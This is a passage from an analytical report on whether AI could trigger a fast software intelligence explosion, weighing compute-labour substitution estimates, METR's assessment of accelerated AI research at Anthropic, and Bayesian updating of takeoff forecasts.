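The 900-fold column matches the company that replaces each researcher with 30 AI systems thinking 30 times as fast. On fixed chips, a fast takeoff needs software to improve six times as fast as it has recently, averaged over a year, and foom needs it to improve 20 times as fast. At −0.4, even unlimited labour would not quite produce a fast takeoff. At −0.2, 900 times the labour would be enough for a fast takeoff, at least until ideas got harder to find, but foom would need far more labour.

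The cap also depends on the weight given to compute. At −0.4, the cap is 5.7 if that weight is a half, 2.8 if it is two-thirds, and about 16 if it is one-third.

### Whether factories are a good guide

Epoch AI has used this formula to argue that a software intelligence explosion would soon end. It had no good estimate of ρ for AI research, so it looked at other parts of the economy. One study put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch AI concluded that if ρ were around this value, the explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient.

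Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that economists usually estimate ρ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold. Applying the result to a millionfold increase in labour assumes that the formula holds far outside the tested range. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because businesses find new methods that suit whatever they have plenty of. Fast-thinking AI might make such adjustments in days or weeks.

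The factory studies also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. The median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be about six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. That is a small number of guesses, but a washing-machine factory has no obvious equivalent to this effect.

Davidson gives more weight to the point that researchers need experiments, rather than compute itself. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on AI of a given ability. A sceptic could reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and that better algorithms don't increase their number. Davidson responds that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs have grown faster than the total supply of compute, yet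 algorithms have kept improving. This is good evidence against a very tight limit on progress, but it doesn't rule out a looser one, because the number of researchers rose over the same period and may have made up for the missing experiments.

He also thinks a cap below 10 is implausible and one below 30 fairly implausible, because abundant AI labour could design better experiments, stop failing ones early, test more ideas at small scale and optimise every part of the training software. This is a judgement about research that nobody has yet done, and he accepts that a sceptic could believe in a low cap.

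Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that compute probably wouldn't hold back the early stages of an explosion. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute could rise 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware, equivalent to five years of normal progress. His later paper with Houlden sets ρ at zero, which he considers a bit too high, so the paper's 60% estimate for a fast takeoff should be somewhat lower.

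### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. They collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and looked at how each company's compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. If wages double relative to the price of compute, and companies respond by using four times as much compute per employee, the elasticity is 2.

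This method gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would make labour a good substitute for compute. A second version measured compute as the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. This gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

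The results conflict because the price of an experiment depends on its size. Compute became much cheaper, and companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it, which is what we would expect if compute could replace labour. But an experiment at the scale of the largest models became more expensive, because those models grew so quickly. The price of these experiments rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a larger share of their budgets on them, which suggests that companies couldn't do without them.

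Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, the number of frontier-scale experiments therefore hardly changes in their data, so the second estimate could be badly wrong. Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's spending in the same year is very different, with 90% of research and development compute going to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The second estimate is also imprecise. Allowing for errors in the data, its 95% interval reaches about 0.7, the figure for manufacturing.

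Their theoretical result is more useful than either estimate. If the elasticity is above 1, a software explosion requires only that the returns to research effort outpace the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. If it is exactly 1, the returns must do so after being scaled by labour's share of research effort, as in the correction by two-thirds. If it is below 1, compute limits research effort, so an explosion requires each improvement in algorithms to make the next proportional improvement easier to find. If improvements did get easier in this way, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

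### Doing more tasks and doing them more cheaply

All these models treat many weak researchers as equal to fewer strong ones. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, objects that no number of first-year computer-science students could do the work of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's own model, research consists of many tasks, and AI can improve by becoming able to do more of them (capability) or by doing more work per chip on those it can already do (efficiency).

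An explosion requires AI to become more efficient and to do nearly all of the work. If AI becomes very efficient but half the work still requires people, Tadepalli's central estimate of 0.61 for the elasticity between tasks implies that total research can rise at most about sixfold, however much AI labour there is. With 90% of the work automated, the limit is about 370-fold. If AI can do nearly everything but doesn't become more efficient, a fixed stock of chips supplies a fixed amount of labour, which the company can only spread across more tasks.

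Tadepalli calculates a separate r for each kind of improvement, and an explosion needs both to exceed 1. The efficiency returns are the growth in efficiency divided by the growth in research staff, again in natural logarithms per year:

efficiency returns = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

For capability, he uses the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The horizon is the length of task, in the time it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, a growth rate of 1.93 a year. He attributes 46% of this to better software and the rest to more compute. From the range of task lengths in METR's tests, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before (the source of the 1.31 below):

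capability returns = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them. He stresses that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the data are too weak and the ranges are partly a matter of choice. The more reliable result is that efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations.

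The largest source of uncertainty is how fast AI is becoming more efficient. Knowing this rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all five other inputs together. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

Tadepalli's model leaves out compute for experiments, which may be the main obstacle. It also attributes all past efficiency gains to growth in research staff. If total research effort grew by 1.15 a year, as in the calculation with OpenAI's compute, the efficiency returns would be 0.8 rather than 1.07, before any further correction for fixed chips. On the other hand, he measures efficiency partly from the falling price of reaching a given score on a science test, which can't capture AI that becomes better than any person at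 choosing what to research. So his 49% could be too high or too low.

### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback from better AI to faster research is already strong enough to sustain itself. They multiply three quantities, and the acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1:

returns to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points gained from better algorithms

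They put the returns to research at 1, because algorithms and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. They set the third quantity at 6.5, meaning a 1% improvement in algorithms adds 0.065 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each extra point therefore has to raise research effort by about 15% (1 / 6.5).

To see how close AI is to this, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive. If the whole fourfold gain came with those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9%. To reach the threshold, 16 points would have had to raise research effort about tenfold, so the feedback is "not currently strong enough", at a little over half the required strength.

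Cunningham and colleagues say the self-reported gain is very likely too high, and a true gain of twofold would mean only about 4% per point. But the threshold could also be too high. They mention another estimate in which all software improvements together amount to tenfold a year, rather than threefold. If research effort still grew threefold, the returns to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7% per point. Their conclusion could therefore reverse depending on how fast software is really improving, which is the same gap in the data that Tadepalli found.

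The 9% is also an average over a period when the feedback was probably getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. More recent index points may be worth more than earlier ones, so the average could understate the feedback's current strength.

A strong feedback loop might still be temporary. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already reaches 50% of the chip's maximum speed, AI can make that code at most twice as fast. If two processes each account for half the cost of training, making one of them free only halves the total. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which AI quickly improves the parts it can, after which further progress depends on the others.

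METR paid for AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but progress roughly levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, and their returns diminished much more slowly. One task and one system can't show how later models would do, but an automated company would need agents that kept finding improvements for much longer.

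### Algorithms that only pay off at large scale

James Tillman, who discussed the limits of software with Davidson, argues that many of the best algorithms help only in very large training runs, and that this would hold back automated researchers working on fixed hardware. Hans Gundlach and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They retrained older types of language model with and without particular innovations, and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit grew with scale multiplied efficiency by about 2,700, and the other changes multiplied it by only about 2.6.

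Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with two simple formulas, in which A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. In the first, capability is A × T, so making the algorithms ten times better always makes the AI ten times more capable. In the second, capability is T multiplied by whichever of A and T is smaller. If both are 100, capability is 10,000, and raising A to 1,000 changes nothing because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms.

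The evidence greatly affects the other estimates. Tadepalli's efficiency returns would be about 0.1 if he used only the gains that don't depend on scale. Davidson and Houlden make a much smaller adjustment for the same problem, from 3 to 1.7. They base it on image recognition, where efficiency at a fixed level of ability doubled every 16 months, compared with every 9 months by the usual measure.

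The value of 0.1 is probably too pessimistic. A fixed stock of chips in a takeoff would be enormous, so researchers could look for algorithms that work well at that scale, even if they would be useless on a single machine. Companies may also have found methods that suit growing hardware because their hardware was growing. If it stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that suit the hardware they had, as university groups with few chips already do. Cunningham and colleagues think rapid self-improvement might still be possible in this way. But because companies would be looking for different methods, past progress is a poor guide to how quickly they would find them.

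### Experiments that would settle it

Randomly assigning compute and labour to research teams would test the elasticity far better than company accounts do. Some teams could get ten times the usual compute, some ten times the labour and some both, and their progress on the same problem could then be compared. Random assignment matters because companies normally give their best researchers the most chips, so it is hard to tell whether the researchers or the chips produced the results.

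Running this test with human labour is expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour instead. That would also allow the much larger differences in labour between teams that the test needs. With equal weights and fixed compute, ten times the labour should raise output 2.4-fold if ρ is −0.4, 2.8-fold if it is −0.2 and 3.2-fold if it is zero. Ordinary variation between teams could easily hide gaps that small. With 1,000 times the labour, the predicted increases are about 5-fold, 10-fold and 32-fold. The result would apply only to AI of the quality used in the test, because a few better agents may make progress where a thousand weak ones would get stuck.

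How much research slows when compute is cut also gives evidence about the weights. AI researchers in one set of interviews guessed that with a tenth of the compute they would make progress 40% more slowly. With equal weights and ρ at zero, the formula gives 68%. Matching their guess would require a weight on compute of only about 0.22, and the correction for fixed hardware would then reduce r by about a fifth rather than by two-thirds. A company could check this within months by cutting the compute budgets of randomly chosen teams. It could get a rougher answer within days by asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

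AI companies could reduce the uncertainty about efficiency without running any experiments by publishing how much compute they used to train each model released since 2024, and how much each takes to run at a given level of performance. This would narrow the range that matters most in Tadepalli's simulations. To estimate r, outsiders would also need the growth in research staff and in compute for experiments over the same period, since his current figures compare efficiency and staffing over different years.

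Testing whether small experiments are enough would take more compute. Researchers would find new algorithms using small training runs, then measure how much of their advantage remained at 10, 100 and 1,000 times the scale. If most of it remained, automated researchers could test many ideas on a fixed stock of chips, which would be strong evidence for Davidson's view. If the ranking of algorithms kept changing with scale, each promising idea would need its own large, slow test. Only a few companies can afford the largest runs, but they already collect much of the data whenever they scale up a new design.

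## Measuring whether AI already speeds up AI research

Anthropic now seems to improve its AI models about twice as fast as it did in 2024 and most of 2025, probably mainly because it uses AI in its research. METR reached this conclusion after working with the company's internal data for eleven weeks. If the estimate is right, Anthropic made about two years of progress in one year, whereas a fast takeoff would need three years of progress in one year.

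### What METR examined

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and saw data on training compute, staff numbers, algorithmic efficiency and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR didn't ask to try those models itself.

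The unreleased models matter because outsiders otherwise see only the models a company sells. Three of them finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR recorded when most Anthropic employees could start using each model, so it could place unreleased and released models on the same timeline.

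METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. The bigger problem is that Anthropic had the right to redact anything confidential, and it removed what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions cover METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, and measuring algorithmic progress would do the most to reduce the uncertainty in Tadepalli's simulations.

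Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That may well be true, but the redactions mean outsiders have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

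### Where the figure of 1.9 comes from

Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. METR compared how fast the AECI scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. Thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main result, that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other methods of analysis give different answers.

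| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
| --- | --- |
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from other companies included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how difficulty varies between tests. That assumption matters because this kind of index must estimate test difficulty and model ability from the same results. If the hardest tests are only slightly harder than the rest, a model that passes them has improved less than it seems. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the range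 of 1.1 to 2.9 deserves as much attention as the formal interval.

Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make 1.9 too high. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, so that including them distorts the comparison.

Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before October 2025. If its normal pace was 25% faster than the measured one, the estimated acceleration would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5. But the newest models make a lasting change look more likely than a single jump. They raised the estimate to 1.9 from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with Claude Haiku 5.5, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

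The largest doubt about the index is that its tasks have answers a computer or a language model can grade, while much of research consists of vaguer problems, such as deciding which experiment is worth running. METR's *Notes* include a study from March 2026 in which coding agents wrote changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests, but the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them. Faster progress on graded tasks could therefore overstate the gain in useful research.

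The estimate may also be too low. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's summary, reports that some growth rates have recently risen further and that AECI has sometimes understated the growth of AI's real-world effects.

### Compute, hiring or AI

An obvious alternative explanation is faster growth in training compute. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a popular analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, had suggested that the model's large jump came partly from its larger size. METR, which had Anthropic's internal figures for training compute, says it is confident that compute did not start to grow faster.

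A change big enough to explain the result would have been easy to notice. At 1.9 times the normal pace, effective compute grows about 80-fold in a year instead of the usual tenfold. If algorithms improved at their usual rate, training compute would have to grow about 32-fold in that year to reach that.

That leaves better algorithms and better data, which come from either more people or more help from AI. METR subjectively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

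The public evidence for the 80% is thin. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up, and Anthropic's staff had no agreed view. METR thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025, so AI's contribution must have grown over the year.

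For now, AI mostly assists human researchers. Bot Mutiny reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, although staff described "signs of life".

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it intends to take as its models improve, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Ajeya Cotra describes the threshold's two conditions in a blog post, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and it must be plausible that the cause is automation rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

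In August, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). It was less sure in the private version of the same document. Brinsa reports that METR used figures from that version to calculate an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

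Anthropic said in early November, in the prospectus for its public share offering, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks it already has. She may be right, but the policy sets a slightly harder test than METR's. METR compared the present pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate from before AI helped much. If that rate was 10% above METR's baseline, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to 1.7. McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against the policy.

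### How much faster the researchers would have to work

Cotra explains that doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the work of researchers. If algorithms supply half of normal progress and training compute grows as usual, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. She uses a range of two to three times.

Cotra also gives labour and compute for experiments equal weight, and in effect sets the substitution parameter ρ to zero. The rate of discovery then rises with the square root of labour, so making discoveries two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour.

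The answer depends heavily on the size of the acceleration and how well labour can substitute for compute. The table assumes that AI caused all of the acceleration and that half of normal progress comes from algorithms. The last two columns use the formula for research output with equal weights on labour and compute.

| Overall acceleration | Needed speed-up in algorithms | Labour needed if ρ is 0 | Labour needed if ρ is −0.4 |
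| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times | 2.9 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 8 times | 17 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times | 1,700 times |

Cotra then raises her estimate to about tenfold, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. She stresses that this means researchers doing everything ten times faster, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers. In informal polls on Anthropic's Slack, staff said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October.

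Cotra finds the match surprisingly close, but it only weakly supports her estimate, because 12 lies between the 8 and the 17 in the table, and true accelerations of 1.3 and 3 would have needed very different amounts of labour. The bottom row is more useful, because if later data showed a threefold acceleration from AI assistance alone, it would be hard to believe that a shortage of compute limits research as tightly as a ρ of −0.4 implies.

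### Whether the acceleration will compound

Cotra's larger claim is that a simple extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. For example, suppose each two years' worth of progress doubles the pace. Anthropic made its last two years' worth of progress in twelve months, so the next two years' worth would take six months, the following two years' worth would take three, and the whole series would finish within a year.

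METR's estimate doesn't show that this is happening. It compares one average rate with another, so it fits a single step up to a new steady pace as well as it fits the start of a series. Some of the increase also had causes other than AI, and those may not repeat. Three possible futures would look quite different within a year:

| From October 2026 | Progress by April 2027 | Progress by October 2027 |
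| --- | --- | --- |
| Pace stays at twice the old rate | 1 year | 2 years |
| Pace doubles steadily over the year | 1.2 years | 2.9 years |
| Each two years' worth takes half as long as the last | 2 years | No finite limit |

If the old pace was 15 index points a year, Anthropic's best internal model would gain 15 points by April in the first case and 30 in the last. The first and middle cases would differ by only about 3 points, which is too little to distinguish them using one model's score. Yet the middle case would come very close to a fast takeoff by October 2027.

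Whether the pace can keep doubling depends partly on the time between generations of models. Three training runs finished within about four months in 2026, but the models may share the same pretraining. If they do, the interval between entirely new models is longer.

METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data or compute would stop progress in the following twelve months. It is not confident in this assessment, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

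Some people extrapolate instead from how much AI research is already automated. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Benjamin Todd, in a comment quoted by thezvi, says this trend suggests that Claude will lead most of the research by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year.

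Such dates depend on the shape of the curve. A straight line through the two figures passes 50% in February 2027 and 100% a year later, while an S-shaped curve passes 50% in October 2026 and 95% in March 2027. Even with a correct forecast of the share, we would not know how much faster the research would go, since the last tasks to be automated may be the ones that limit the overall pace.

### The public index and the sceptical case

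In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam argued against an explosion on the grounds that research has diminishing returns and that the public Epoch Capabilities Index was still on its earlier trend. He was right about the index. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months later, a rise of about 16 points a year. If the best public score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before from October 2025, it would have reached about 179 by September 2026. At 1.4 times the earlier pace, it would have reached about 172.

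Naam wrote before METR published its results, and the public index can't measure progress in models that a company keeps private. Anthropic could also have progressed more slowly than its rivals at first and then caught up, in which case its own progress would speed up while the best score in the industry stayed on trend. The two measurements are therefore compatible. But if Anthropic was only catching up, its speedup is a much less worrying sign of a takeoff, because catching up is easier than pulling ahead.

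The two indices are hard to compare directly. Forecasting AI Futures suggests that Anthropic may tune its models more to its internal tests, which would inflate its scores, and mentions that Naam used a Claude model to convert Mythos Preview's score.

The argument about diminishing returns is harder to settle. METR's staff started from a similar position. They expected that a clear acceleration would need a remarkable increase in some input other than compute, and they now think AI labour is that input. Cotra also accepts that ideas get harder to find, so she thinks the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. She and Naam disagree about whether AI labour will grow faster than the difficulty of finding ideas. A year of faster progress at one company slightly favours Cotra's view, but it is too short to show which will grow faster.

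Revenue is a check that doesn't depend on graded tasks, but it can also mislead. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so overall growth rises as Anthropic's share of the total increases, even if neither company speeds up.

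METR's assessment covers only Anthropic. OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express, but a company's claim about its own progress is much weaker evidence than measurements by outsiders. A similar assessment at OpenAI or Google DeepMind would help to show whether the acceleration is general or reflects one company catching up.

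### Ranking the measures

Some of the common measures could hardly show a self-sustaining loop even if one were under way.

| Measure, from least to most useful | Recent reading | What a self-sustaining loop would look like |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of code written by AI | Over 80% at Anthropic | Nothing distinctive, because the share can't pass 100% |
| Staff surveys | About 12 times as productive | Reported gains multiply with each new model, in answer to the same careful question |
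| Length of task AI can complete | About tenfold a year | The doubling time keeps shrinking after one-off causes have ended |
| Capability per unit of compute | Redacted by Anthropic | Each halving of the compute needed for a given ability takes less time than the one before |
| Overall rate of progress | 1.9 times the old rate at Anthropic | Each equal gain in ability takes less time than the one before |

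The amount of code produced is the easiest of these measures to count and the least informative. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that its engineers each produced eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before AI wrote much of it. The company adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, nevertheless argues that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. A simple calculation shows how this could happen. If coding contributes a third of the value of research and the other parts stay the same, eight times as much code doubles the output (8^(1/3) = 2). But AI may write longer code, and more code that nobody needs. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

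Tests of particular coding skills have similar limits. Anthropic asks each new model to make some training code run faster, and Tom's Hardware reports that the gain rose from about threefold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. That is a large improvement in skill, but it doesn't mean that training real models became 52 times cheaper, because engineers have already heavily optimised the code for real runs. The figures are Anthropic's own, and nobody has audited them.

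Staff surveys cover the whole job, but people are bad at judging how long their work would have taken without help. In a review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, METR (2026) criticised the company's survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026) asked exactly what the question was and how long people had spent on it. The October poll is even weaker evidence because staff voted with emoji. Reported gains have risen from fourfold to sixfold to 12-fold in 2026, as one would expect from a feedback loop, but the surveys differ too much for the rise to be strong evidence of one.

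The length of task a model can complete is a better measure, because METR tests the models directly. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) puts the growth in this length at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, because companies can shift compute into reinforcement learning only until it makes up a sizeable part of their spending. If task length kept growing faster after that, it would be real evidence of a feedback loop. METR's current tasks may be too short to show this, since METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

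Capability per unit of compute is the closest measure of what AI research produces. If the training compute needed for a fixed level of ability halved in eight months, then in six, then in four, while research staff and experiments grew no faster than before, better AI would be the most likely cause of the speedup. Anthropic has much of this data and METR has seen it, so the main obstacle is that nobody else has access to it.

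The overall rate of progress is the most useful measure for judging a takeoff, because a fast takeoff is by definition a high overall rate. The other data are still needed to explain a rise in that rate, since a surge in chips or a change of benchmark could also produce one. If three new internal models in a row each made the same gain in less time than the one before, on tests that none of them had nearly mastered, that would be far stronger evidence than another average over a year. Outsiders can look for similar changes in public records of discoveries, as Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR did in August for cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Those records depend less on a company's choice of tests, but they may show a change only some time after it begins.

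## Weighing the indicators together

Someone who gives a fast takeoff a 20% chance should raise that estimate to about 33% if outsiders confirm that AI research has doubled in speed, and if such a doubling is twice as likely when a fast takeoff is coming as when it isn't. Another quarter of chip sales on trend should leave the estimate unchanged. The arithmetic is easy, but choosing a starting estimate and noticing when two findings have the same cause are harder.

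### Choosing the event and the starting probability

The event being predicted needs a definition and a deadline, because a prediction that AI will "speed up a lot" fits almost any outcome. The example here is a fast takeoff in which the whole year of rapid progress ends before 2029.

The closest published forecast comes from a survey that METR (2025) ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. Participants estimated the probability that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among eight people with experience of AI research or AI forecasting, and 8% among ten superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting competitions. This event differs slightly from the one considered here. It is harder to reach because the pace has to last for two years, but easier because the comparison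 is with an earlier and probably slower period.

Many other forecasts are conditional. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), forecaster Eli Lifland gives a 30% chance that AI will go from automating all of a company's coding to superintelligence in less than a year. If automated coding had a 50% chance of arriving early enough for this to happen before 2029, the chance of both would be 15%. Using 30% as the starting probability would assume that automated coding is certain to arrive in time.

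The starting forecast must also predate the evidence. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes a newer forecast that the AI Futures Project published after METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026. Its forecasters gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, and METR's assessment was the biggest single influence on them. Anyone who started from that range and then raised it because of the assessment would be counting the same evidence twice. The August 2025 survey avoids this problem.

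### Updating the odds

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 20% chance is 0.2 / 0.8, or odds of 0.25. Each new reading changes the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the reading is if a fast takeoff is coming than if it isn't:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

probability = odds / (1 + odds)

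These ratios are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Suppose outsiders with full access to the data confirm that AI has doubled the speed of research at several companies. If we would see this confirmation in 80% of cases where a fast takeoff is coming and in 40% of cases where it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 2. The odds of a fast takeoff then rise from 0.25 to 0.5, and the probability from 20% to 33%.

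The 40% estimate needs the most thought. Research could double in speed and then slow down again once AI had improved the easy parts. If only 10% of the cases without a fast takeoff included such a doubling, the ratio would be 8 and the probability would rise to 67%.

Next, suppose chip sales keep growing about 2.5-fold a year. This is roughly as likely either way, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 33%. (The absence of a surge counts slightly against a takeoff driven by hardware, but that was already very unlikely.)

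Finally, suppose researchers show that algorithms found in small experiments keep most of their advantage in training runs 1,000 times larger. If the ratio is again 2, the odds rise to 1 and the probability to 50%.

### Correcting for overlap

That 50% may be too high, because the last finding could help explain the doubling. If small experiments are a good guide to large training runs, AI systems can test many ideas with little compute, which may be how research became twice as fast. Someone who already knew about the doubling would then have partly expected the last finding.

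The correct ratio compares the probability of the result with and without a coming fast takeoff, given that the doubling has happened. Suppose small-scale findings would hold up in 65% of cases where a doubling precedes a fast takeoff, and in 50% of cases where a doubling occurs but no fast takeoff follows. The ratio is then 1.3 rather than 2, which raises the odds of a fast takeoff from 0.5 to 0.65 and the probability from 33% to 39%.

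Anyone who plans to raise their estimate if the findings hold up has to be willing to lower it if they don't. Using the same numbers, the ratio for a failure is 35% / 50%, or 0.7, which lowers the probability from 33% to 26%.

The starting figure matters more than the correction for overlap. With the corrected ratios, the superforecasters' 8% becomes 18%, the experts' 20% becomes 39%, and a starting figure of 50% becomes 72%. The ratios are also uncertain. If the ratio is between 1.5 and 3 for the confirmed doubling and between 1 and 1.7 for the scaling result, starting figures between 8% and 20% give final figures from 12% to 56%.

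METR's estimate for Anthropic is not yet a confirmed doubling. Suppose that such an assessment would report a doubling 90% of the time when there was one and 30% of the time when there wasn't. The report would then appear in 78% of cases where a fast takeoff is coming (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3) and in 54% of cases where it isn't (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3). The likelihood ratio is about 1.4, compared with 2 for a confirmed doubling, so the report would raise a 20% probability of a fast takeoff to 27%.

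### How much each indicator is worth

METR's survey gives some idea of how differently people can judge the same evidence. It asked what participants would think if AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose from 8% to 18%, which implies a ratio of about 2.5. The experts' median only went from 20% to 20.5%, which implies a ratio of almost exactly 1. (These ratios come from the medians of very small groups, so they are rough.)

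Both groups agreed that they would learn little about the likelihood of a fast takeoff if AI beat human experts on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning tasks that take people about a day. Many of them already expected AI to do this by 2027, whether or not a fast takeoff followed.

In the table below, "strong" means a likelihood ratio of about 3 or more, "moderate" means 1.5 to 3, and "weak" means closer to 1. Each rating is a judgement based on the evidence for that indicator, and applies to the reading that would change the estimate, not to the present reading.

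| Indicator | Route it bears on | Present reading | Reading that would change the estimate | Weight and reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
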